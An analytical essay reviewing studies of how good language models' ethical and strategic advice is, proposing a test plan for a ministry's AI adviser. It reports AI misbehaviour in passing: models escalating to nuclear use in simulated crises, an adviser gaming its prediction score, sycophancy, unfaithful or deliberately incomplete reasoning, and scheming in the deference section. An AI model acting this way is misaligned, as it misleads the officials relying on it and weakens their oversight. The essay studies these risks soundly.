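Some of an adviser's claims will prove true or false within a year or two. Forethought suggests using the accuracy of those claims to decide how far to trust the rest of a scenario. If the adviser opposes the virus research partly because it expects two neighbouring countries to object and the laboratory to miss its safety deadline, the ministry can check both predictions.

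The ministry should choose which predictions to record, because an adviser could improve its score by making easy ones. Even then, the ministry won't be able to check all of the advice this way. If the minister rejects an option, nobody can check the predictions about what would have happened under it. And correct predictions about neighbouring governments don't show that the adviser gave the right weight to the safety of those governments' citizens.

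### Recognising greater wisdom

Johnson and colleagues ask how people would know if an AI became wiser than they are, and leave the question open. Experts could easily rate the worse of two advisers higher. Suppose a panel of experts is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no decisions. An adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, will agree with the panel only 77 per cent of the time. Another adviser imitates the panel and agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, differing only at random. The panel would prefer this second adviser, although it is right only 77 per cent of the time.

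People can sometimes recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. The minister's officials forgot that somebody might misuse a published method, but could see that it mattered once somebody pointed it out. Testers could therefore focus on cases where the panel and the adviser disagree, and count how often the panel changes its mind after reading the adviser's reasons. They would need to separate insight from persuasiveness, for instance by having the adviser also argue for recommendations it had rejected. If those arguments persuaded the panel just as often, its changes of mind would not be evidence of the adviser's wisdom. An adviser whose reasons nobody could follow would fail this test even if it were right, but the minister would have little basis for trusting it anyway.

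Because no test before use can settle the matter, Johnson and colleagues argue that people should introduce such systems slowly. This is sensible for frequent, reversible mistakes but gives much less protection against rare disasters. If 200 decisions pass without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent per decision, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Going slowly also does harm if the adviser is better than the officials it would help, especially if technological change speeds up before anyone has learned to use the adviser.

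### A test plan for a government adviser

Suppose the health ministry wants an adviser to help it decide which research to fund. It could proceed in six steps:

1. An independent team collects 60 test cases and keeps them secret from the developer. Some come from unpublished files, some concern decisions made after the model's release, and some are invented. The team plants a serious error in half of them.
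2. The adviser and experienced officials each write a recommendation for every case, and an editor puts them all in the same format. Eight experts from different fields rate them without knowing who wrote which. If one expert's reliability is 0.23, the average of eight has a reliability of about 0.7. Two model judges also rate them, and the team investigates large disagreements.
3. The team asks the adviser about each case in several ways, and counts contradictory probabilities and unjustified changes of recommendation.
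4. A model from another company attacks each recommendation, and officials check its objections against the files.
5. For a year, the adviser comments on real applications, but officials see its comments only after they have decided. The team chooses short-term predictions for it to make and scores them.
6. The ministry then provides the advice for a random half of about 160 small, reversible decisions. This would give it about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in good outcomes from 60 to 80 per cent.

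The ministry should set a pass mark for each test beforehand instead of adding the scores together, so that elegant reasoning can't make up for missing half the planted errors. It should replace any case that the developer has seen, and forbid training the adviser on the experts' ratings. Passing would justify giving the adviser a role in routine funding decisions. The bird flu proposal is unlike most routine decisions, so the minister should still give little weight to a bare recommendation about it and rely mainly on the objections and options that her officials can check for themselves.

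## How good language models' ethical advice is

Researchers have already run some of these tests, though mostly on personal dilemmas rather than decisions like the minister's. In the easiest studies to run, people say which advice they prefer. A few others test whether a model identifies the morally relevant facts, weighs them sensibly and gives good reasons. The models named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, even in studies published in 2026.

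### Against a newspaper columnist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a column in the New York Times. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had GPT-4 answer 20 questions from the column. GPT-4's training data ended before Appiah wrote his replies, so the model couldn't have copied them. The researchers showed it one of his other replies and adjusted their instructions until its answers resembled his in length and layout.

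Raters didn't know who had written each answer, and imagined that the problem was their own. Some scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and others saw both answers and chose the more useful one.

| Raters | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
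| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Only the online group's preference for GPT-4 was too large to attribute to chance. The 110 choices in the last row, made by about a dozen academics and clergy, are too few to detect a modest preference either way. Still, matching a respected columnist was impressive for a model that is now more than three years old.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of this work, reuses the 2023 ratings and adds an experiment, again using GPT-4, with 642 people recruited online. People who didn't know the sources chose GPT-4's advice 53.7 per cent of the time. Others saw the same advice with the sources labelled and chose GPT-4's 46.8 per cent of the time, so labelling alone lowered its share by about seven percentage points.

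A third group read only the dilemmas and said whom they would rather consult. They chose AI 27.4 per cent of the time, but they were not judging which answer was more useful. On four dilemmas, people liked AI less after reading its advice. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these dilemmas, such as whether to move beach gear that somebody had left unattended, were less emotional than the others. Appiah had told those readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

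A larger study of a later model, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. But Meincke and colleagues point out that some of Appiah's columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have been trained on his answers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such tests.

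The main objection is that lay people's approval doesn't make advice correct. One of the 20 dilemmas in the first study came from a man who had been with his spouse for 15 years. When they met, he said he worked as a consultant, but he lived on $25,000 a month from a trust fund. His relatives had always advised him to keep the money secret, and he asked whether he should now reveal it. GPT-4 encouraged him to, and sensibly pointed out that his spouse, a hard-working doctor, might have chosen shorter hours. But it treated the problem as one of withholding information, and never mentioned his lie about consulting or his relatives' advice. Someone could easily like the answer without noticing either omission.

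Terwiesch and Meincke add that developers train models to be agreeable, which may raise the models' ratings, and that averaging ratings penalises controversial advice. A reader might do better with two answers, one deserving a 7 and the other a 1, than with a single answer deserving a 5, because she can ignore the bad one.

### Preferring the machine and recognising it

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage, and the other was among the best written by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. The participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and agreed with them more. They saw no clear difference in compassion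 or bias.

The preference was modest. When judging intelligence, the typical participant chose GPT-4's passage in three more pairs than they chose the student's. The average difference across all ten qualities was 1.4 pairs.

At this stage, only seven people guessed that a machine had written some of the passages. When the researchers told participants this and asked them to identify the machine's passages, 80 per cent were right about more than half the pairs. Asked how the passages differed, 70 per cent mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length. If style helped people recognise the machine's passages, it may also have led them to prefer those passages. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, makes this argument.

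The task was also much easier than giving advice. Some of the actions were plainly wrong, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Judging either kind requires little weighing of competing considerations.

### Raters who give advice for a living

People with experience of giving advice may judge it more strictly. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 people who said they worked in jobs such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. The researchers took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, raters saw four unlabelled replies: the comment with the most votes, another popular comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

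The raters scored both models above both human comments for effectiveness, clarity, support and how well the advice fitted the person. They also ranked the models higher overall, and by a wider margin when asked to imagine someone following the advice for several months. GPT-4o might have seen some of the original threads in training, but it also beat the top comments when three of the researchers rated advice on 20 newer posts.

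GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality, although GPT-5 seemed a little less sycophantic. The difference in their overall rankings could be due to chance. Even so, the results don't suggest that progress on general benchmarks had led to better personal advice.

A second experiment suggests that length may explain part of the models' lead. Another 49 raters with similar jobs compared edited versions of the replies. When a language model filled gaps in the top human comments, they grew from an average of 113 words to 317 and ranked first overall. When the model instead followed suggestions from the first group of raters, the comments averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer comments may have been more thorough, or the raters may have just liked longer answers. The raters could only guess at the advice's long-term benefit, because nobody tried it.

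### Picking out the facts that matter

Other studies compare a model's moral verdicts with the average person's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who judged 60 situations. The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's but clearly differed in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. These differences would matter to a minister who asked a model how the public would react to her decision, but they don't show that the models were wrong, because the public may be mistaken.

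Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain why this kind of test can't measure moral skill. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce all their mistakes. They also object that most tests leave out the hardest part of a real moral decision, which is noticing what matters before weighing it. The test writers remove irrelevant details from their stories, use words such as "steal" that reveal what is at stake, and end with a choice between two actions.

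One test divides moral judgment into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why each matters, reaching a conclusion, and saying what else one would need to know. Six models and a group of lay people did all five tasks for 12 published stories. In a second experiment, the models, new lay people and some professional philosophers did the same tasks for 12 new stories, which mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and gave fewer hints in their wording. Nearly 600 people in each experiment compared pairs of answers.

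The researchers gave each model a strength β on each task, with lay people's answers set at 0. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the lay person's is then:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β))

The table uses this formula to convert the published strengths into percentages. A dash means the difference from lay people could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Finding features, published stories | Finding features, new stories | Weighting, published stories | Weighting, new stories |
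|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – | 57% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% | – | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any task, and four did better at finding the relevant features. On the new stories, none did better at finding them and three did worse. On the later tasks, the models' reasons and conclusions were still about as good as lay people's, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information.

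The differences are small, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, would still win about two comparisons in five. The two experiments also used entirely different stories, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole change. For example, the models might have seen the published stories in training. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new stories, which could have given it an advantage. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each story, which set a higher standard than the average person's answer.

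The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task. Kilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the lay people reasoned about as well as professionals. But the raters, who were also lay people, may not have been able to recognise expert reasoning. The raters also often disagreed with one another. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent chose the more popular answer in a pair, while random choices by eight or nine raters would have produced about 64 per cent.

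### Checking the steps

Some researchers specify what good moral reasoning should contain, so that they don't have to rely on raters' general impressions. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) start *Beyond Ethical Alignment* from the philosophical idea of an assistant that helps people deliberate, such as Lara and Deckers' Socratic one. They argue that such an assistant has to infer what an abstract value requires in a particular situation, and then whether an action meets that requirement. In one of their examples, a doctor learns that a dying patient wants help to end his life. An assistant might infer that the value of sanctity requires the doctor to protect life, and then that helping the patient to die would violate that requirement.

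The researchers tested 18 freely available models with up to 72 billion parameters, leaving out models trained to reason at length before answering. The models were worse at working out what a value requires than at applying the resulting rule. Gemma 3 12B, one of the two best models overall, wrote acceptable reasoning 80 per cent of the time on the first step and 98 per cent on the second.

These percentages come from a smaller model trained on human ratings, which was right only 75 per cent of the time in its own tests. If it had been as likely to reject good reasoning as to accept bad reasoning, even a perfect model would have scored about 75 per cent. A score of 98 therefore suggests that the grader was lenient, or that this reasoning was easier to judge than its test examples. The difference between the two steps is better supported, because the models all did worse on the first step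 again when they judged reasoning written by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Even in that test, the comparison isn't quite fair, since the first step used a five-way rating and the second a choice between right and wrong.

*MoReBench* (2025) is much broader and tests stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some of its 1,000 moral scenarios a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own. For each scenario, one of 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted them from −3 to 3, and a second specialist reviewed them. For the virus research, an answer might gain 3 points for mentioning people abroad who never agreed to the risk, and lose 3 for recommending hiding an accident. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, and 24 per cent concern bringing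 them together.

The criteria don't favour one conclusion over another. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same. The benchmark can therefore assess reasoning about questions where thoughtful people disagree. But a model gets no credit for an important consideration that neither specialist thought of. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers also calculate a score that corrects for length.

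*MoReBench* finds that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predict how well it reasons about morality. Kumar and colleagues' findings for GPT-4o and GPT-5 agree. The models tested in *MoReBench* also favoured particular moral theories, especially Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges each act by the total happiness it produces, and Kant's ethics of duty. *MoReBench* suggests that common training methods may be the cause. A minister who thinks mainly in terms of fair agreements between people might therefore get worse help than a colleague who adds up benefits.

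### Inaction and wording

How well a model weighs moral considerations is easier to test when two versions of a question should get the same answer. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. An earlier version of the paper lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 among the models. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they usually recommended doing nothing, and more often than people did. A second study with 490 participants found the same preference for inaction.

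Psychologists call this preference "omission bias", and people have it too. It isn't always a mistake, and Johnson and colleagues recommend similar caution for AI systems that act on their own. But the minister is responsible for what happens whether or not she acts. If she asks whether to replace a laboratory's failing filters, a bias towards leaving them alone doesn't make the advice any safer.

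The second study also found that, unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. If a woman asks such a model whether she should tell her friend that the friend's husband is having an affair, it will tend to advise her to keep quiet, but if she asks whether she should keep quiet, it will tend to advise her to tell. In an interview for PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier warned people not to rely uncritically on models' advice, even though their answers can seem compelling.

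Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' choices. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments are unsupported because the format of the questions distorted the results.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, who rarely ask a model just to choose between labelled options. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Sonnet sometimes declined to choose, and the researchers had to press them for an answer. A long explanation of both sides gives users something to think about even if the model's final "no" is unreliable, but users who only want to know what to do will rely on that final answer.

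### Noticing, weighing and justifying

Models appear to be best at justifying a view. In the comparisons with a columnist, students and forum users, people liked the models' answers at least as much as the human ones. Even on stories where some models missed relevant facts, their reasons and conclusions were no worse than people's. This makes a missed fact more dangerous, because readers have little reason to look for omissions in a well-argued answer.

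The evidence on how well models weigh competing considerations is more mixed. There is no agreed answer to how much consent should count against lives saved, so a model that leans towards Bentham or Kant may not be mistaken. But the right choice doesn't depend, under any moral theory, on whether the question asks about speaking or keeping quiet. Older models' answers clearly did change with this wording, and anyone can check a newer model in a minute by asking the same question both ways.

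Noticing is the hardest of the three to judge from these studies, because in nearly all of them somebody had already reduced the situation to a few paragraphs. The best evidence that models are weak at it comes from 12 stories and models that developers have since replaced, and the models' disadvantage was small. Newer models may have overcome it, but a good score on a tidy dilemma wouldn't show that they had, and the minister's papers are much longer and less tidy than any of these stories.

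She could test this by adapting the method of planting errors. Her officials could take the file on an old decision and add one true but easily overlooked sentence that changes the moral question, such as a note that the people living beside the laboratory had never heard about the research. They would then ask the adviser what to do, without telling it to look for anything, and check whether its answer mentioned the neighbours.

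## How good language models' strategic advice is

Strategic advice is about which aims and actions to pursue when other people will respond and feedback is slow. For example, if a health minister bans research on a virus, the scientists may move to a country with weaker safety rules, and she may not learn for years what they did there. A good adviser would raise this possibility before she decides.

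Studies have tested only parts of language models' skill at giving strategic advice. The clearest measurements of accuracy come from a task in which nobody responds to the adviser's choice, and the studies that include rivals who respond are simulations.

### Picking successful ventures

In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested whether language models could tell which new ventures would succeed. They used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so nobody could have looked up the results.

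GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project. Nineteen models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more money, so each model made 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, each judging some of them. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as banking and venture capital, ranked the 30 projects on camera without using any technology.

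A rank correlation of 1 means that a forecaster ranked the projects exactly in order of money raised, and 0 means that the ranking was unrelated to the money raised. The last column shows how much a forecaster's five top-ranked projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
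| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The best model's lead over the best investor is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.063). Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates the models' advantage. But the average model's correlation was 0.51, still higher than the best investor's. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's made the forecast less accurate, lowering the correlation to 0.67.

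The last column matters most to someone with money to invest, because five projects raised about 88 per cent of the total. The managers ranked most projects little better than chance but still found most of the big successes. The best investor ranked the projects more accurately but missed half the money raised.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with the same models on 26 other projects. The models did slightly worse, and their ranking changed quite a lot. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.54, so a buyer couldn't be confident that the winner of one tournament would win the next.

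Although the paper calls this skill strategic foresight, picking winners is closer to prediction than to choosing a strategy. Other people had already designed the ventures, the question was the same each time, and the answer was known within weeks. The forecasts didn't affect how much a project raised. An entrepreneur deciding what to make and how to price it needs someone to think of options and work out how customers and competitors would react to each. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results cover only evaluating ventures, and suggest further tests in which competitors respond. For the minister, the tournament is a reason to let a model help rank thirty grant applications by their likely results, but it is little help in deciding whether to have a grant programme.

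Research on business advice also provides less evidence about the earlier steps (spotting opportunities and gathering resources) than about evaluating ideas and launching a business, according to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026).

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had earlier studied how well models write and evaluate business plans. According to the tournament paper, the models' assessments of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists, which is moderate agreement but doesn't show that either group was right. Agreeing with investors may not show much skill, since the tournament's three investors ranged from fairly good to no better than chance.

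### Advice that business owners acted on

A more demanding test is to give people advice, let them act on it and measure what happens. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) did this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

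The researchers randomly gave half of the owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. It was set up to advise small Kenyan businesses and gave three to five practical suggestions in each answer. The other half received a business guide, so that both groups would feel they had received help. Hardly anyone used the guide, and only one owner mentioned it when describing changes to their business. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenues and profits in four surveys.

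On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), so a large average benefit is unlikely. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare owners who had been doing well before the trial with those who had been doing badly. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, estimates that the assistant made results nearly 10 per cent worse for the weaker half and may have improved them by more than 15 per cent for the stronger half. A ministry that compared only average results with and without an adviser would miss a difference like this.

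The two groups asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, but acted on different ones. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices or spend more on advertising. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes what some stronger owners did instead. One internet café started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

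A price cut can reduce a shop's profit. A shopkeeper who buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 earns 20 on each sale. If she cuts the price by 10 per cent, she earns 10 and has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. If the shop next door gets the same advice and cuts its prices too, customers have no reason to switch, and both shops are likely to earn less.

This explanation is less certain than the trial's main result because it comes from exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues argued instead that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. Inexperience with AI may also have contributed, since 80 per cent of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

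The owners' judgment seems to have mattered, but a model running a business on its own doesn't necessarily do better. When Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business in its office, the model sold items at a loss and gave products away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. David Holtz, one of the researchers behind the Kenyan trial, is still optimistic about assistants for business owners. He told Columbia Business School that theirs cost only a few dollars per person and was "just a few tweaks away" from helping nearly everyone, though it would take another trial to confirm this.

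### Fashionable strategies

In Kenya, the models offered both generic and specific ideas, and the owners chose between them. Another study suggests that when models have to choose themselves, they tend to pick whatever is in fashion. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers led by a team at Esade Business School in Barcelona tested seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. The researchers described the work in the Harvard Business Review.

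In each simulation, a model chose between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. The researchers expected the answers to vary if the models took each company's circumstances into account. Instead, the models usually chose the same side, and their preference often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. The researchers think the models learned these preferences from training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

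A model that gives every company the same advice may often be right, but no company learns anything about its own situation from it. A forecaster who gives every laboratory the national accident rate has the same flaw. The advice may also be hard to recognise as generic, because the model can mention a company's products and competitors and still give the answer it would have given anyone.

But giving the same answer isn't always a mistake. When a short description contains little that favours either strategy, choosing the one that usually works may be reasonable. The forced choice may also have exaggerated the problem, since ChatGPT sometimes refused to pick one strategy and recommended both. A stronger test would use pairs of companies whose circumstances clearly call for opposite strategies, and count how often a model recommends the fashionable strategy to both companies. The researchers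 still think models can help managers find alternatives and blind spots.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In politics and war, a plan can fail because an opponent anticipates it. Researchers can't test advice in real crises, so they have models play out simulated ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

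Payne, who works at King's College London, designed a longer game in which two models lead rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both models go through the same steps at the same time:

1. They assess the situation and the opponent.
2. They predict the opponent's next move.
3. They announce what they intend to do.
4. They choose an action, which may differ from the announcement.

The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaces an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident. Only the side that had the accident knows it was unintended.

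GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with each model playing one against a copy of itself. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side escalated to using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats seldom worked, since opponents became less aggressive after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases, accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level.

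| Model | Wins over other models, no deadline | Wins over other models, deadline | Reached battlefield nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It usually held back in games without one, and other models took advantage of this, but it reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in every game with a deadline. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne concludes that people should test a model's safety under different time limits as well as in different scenarios.

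That conclusion is sound, but the game doesn't prove that deadlines caused the change. No scenario was played both with and without a deadline, and those with deadlines also included threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, though he thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadline. Playing the same scenario both ways would settle the question.

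The 95 per cent figure may overstate nuclear use, because it counts every action ranked at or above battlefield use, including some threats. In one game, Claude threatened a strategic nuclear attack, reasoning that this would keep it "below actual nuclear use". The scenarios also encouraged aggression. Some included a warning to the leader that the opportunity might not come again, and in others a country could lose its allies by backing down. A model that escalated in response may have been playing its assigned role well.

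Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether models are more warlike than human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with experts is more relevant to that question, but the models it used are now at least two years old. History isn't a fair comparison either. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne points out that this may be because no crisis has yet put leaders under enough pressure.

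Simulations are better for finding out what a model can do than for estimating how often it would do it. A single game can show that a model that had seemed cautious may recommend a nuclear strike in other circumstances, but twenty-one games with invented countries can't establish how likely an AI adviser is to recommend one to a real president, who would be asking for options, not a move in a game. The results also matter for automated scenario planning. If the models that play foreign governments never make concessions, the tool will overlook peaceful ways out of a crisis.

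### Generic, unstable and identical advice

A good adviser changes its recommendation when an important fact changes, but not when the same facts are presented differently. The models in the Esade study seem to have failed the first requirement, since their answers hardly varied with a company's circumstances.

Models' strategic choices can change with details that should make no difference to strategy. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) tested models on simple two-player games and found that the position of the options strongly affected GPT-4o's choices. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), GPT-4o's behaviour also varied with the language of the instructions, more than that of the other models tested.

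GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to classify. A deadline can be a good reason to change course, because a country that is losing slowly may recover if it has time but not if the game is about to end. The model went worryingly far to avoid losing, however.

Identical advice can harm a group even when it is good for each person who receives it. Suppose five countries each choose a type of vaccine to develop, and every type has a 40 per cent chance of failing. If they choose different types and the failures are independent, the chance that all five countries end up without a vaccine is about 1 per cent. If they all follow the same model's advice and choose the same type, the chance is 40 per cent. Testing the advice given to any one country would not reveal this problem, because each country's choice is reasonable on its own.

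Another problem is that a rival using the same model may be able to predict what it will recommend. Csaszar and colleagues expect that if everyone can get equally good predictions, companies will gain an advantage mainly from private data, asking better questions and acting faster.

None of these studies names a model released in 2026. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4, the two studies of simple games used models from the time of GPT-4o, and the newest models in the crisis games date from late 2025. Newer models may not have some of these failures. Testing a new model with the options reversed is quick, but repeating the Kenyan trial would take several months, and business owners would probably be using a newer model by the time the results came out.

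## Helping people judge or judging for them

The assistant in the Kenyan trial left the owners to choose among its suggestions, so their results depended partly on their own judgment. A developer could try to improve those results by helping the owners choose better, or by having the assistant choose for them. David Manley draws this distinction between AI that improves people's thinking, which needn't be wise itself, and AI that reaches conclusions for them.

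In comments that AI Impacts published, Manley guessed that systems that help people judge could be useful for what he considers the most urgent problem, alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He was less optimistic that making AI wise would help with alignment, except perhaps for systems that reason carefully and openly about human values. A machine that makes judgments can also help people judge if it shows its reasoning. If an AI adviser tells the health minister to refuse the virus research because people abroad would bear most of the risk, she can apply the same reasoning to the next proposal instead of having to ask again.

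### The case for reasoning that people can check

Oscar Delaney's competition essay, *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024), argues that developers shouldn't aim for wise AI yet. He thinks the organisers' definition of wisdom, which is about avoiding large-scale errors, is too close to ordinary good thinking, so he defines it as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition. He illustrates this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. He likens wisdom to the part that has learned from a vast number of games which moves tend to be strong and suggests some almost instantly, and careful reasoning to the part that works through how the game might continue.

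Delaney next argues that people can easily report an intuition but can rarely justify it. AlphaGo can list the moves it favours but can't explain why. Someone who finds a stranger suspicious may not know why either, and any reason she thinks of later may not be the real one. Delaney then imagines a time when AI systems have better intuitions than people, but not so much better that people should trust them blindly. Even a vastly superior system might have the wrong aims. People therefore need to check why a system recommends something, which they can't do if the recommendation is only an intuition.

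He concludes that developers should build systems that reason carefully and report truthfully how they reached their conclusions, while people keep making the overall moral judgments. He would prefer a "Peter Singer AI", which works out step by step what widely shared moral intuitions imply, to a "Dalai Lama AI" whose insights nobody can verify. Much later, once people had good reason to trust AI, he would consider letting it make all important decisions without explaining them.

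Linh Chi Nguyen thought a fuller essay would have asked what attracted the organisers to wisdom and whether any of it was worth keeping. But Delaney's conclusion doesn't depend much on his definition, because unexplained advice is hard to check whatever people call it. A better objection is that people can sensibly trust an intuition that has a good record. Firefighters follow a commander who has often been right about which buildings will collapse, even if he can't explain how he knows. A ministry could test an opaque adviser on hundreds of routine grants. But no such record exists for decisions like the one about bird flu, where Delaney's argument is much stronger.

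He also assumes that developers can train a system to describe its reasoning truthfully, though models don't always do so. The minister's officials could still check the written argument. If its premises are true and the conclusion follows, it supports refusing the grant regardless of how the system reached that conclusion. They would have more trouble discovering that the system had left something out on purpose.

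### When people can't check

Sometimes people don't have time to check an AI system's advice. Suppose an intruder is encrypting 500 hospital computers a minute and an AI system proposes to disconnect the network. If an official spends 20 minutes reviewing the proposal, the intruder will encrypt another 10,000 computers. The ministry could instead review a rule beforehand, such as one that lets the system disconnect office computers but never ventilators. This works for foreseeable emergencies in which people can reverse the system's action afterwards. It wouldn't have helped during the Cuban missile crisis, when nobody had prepared a rule for the situation.

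In other cases the checker is less able than the system. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI systems improve, people who refuse to defer to them on a growing range of decisions will find it increasingly hard to compete. It recommends handing over safety research and strategy only to systems slightly more capable than the work requires. Deferring also goes well only if the systems aren't scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on them. If Redwood Research is right, Delaney's approach can't last, but it would still be useful preparation, because people can best learn which systems deserve trust while they can still check much of the work.

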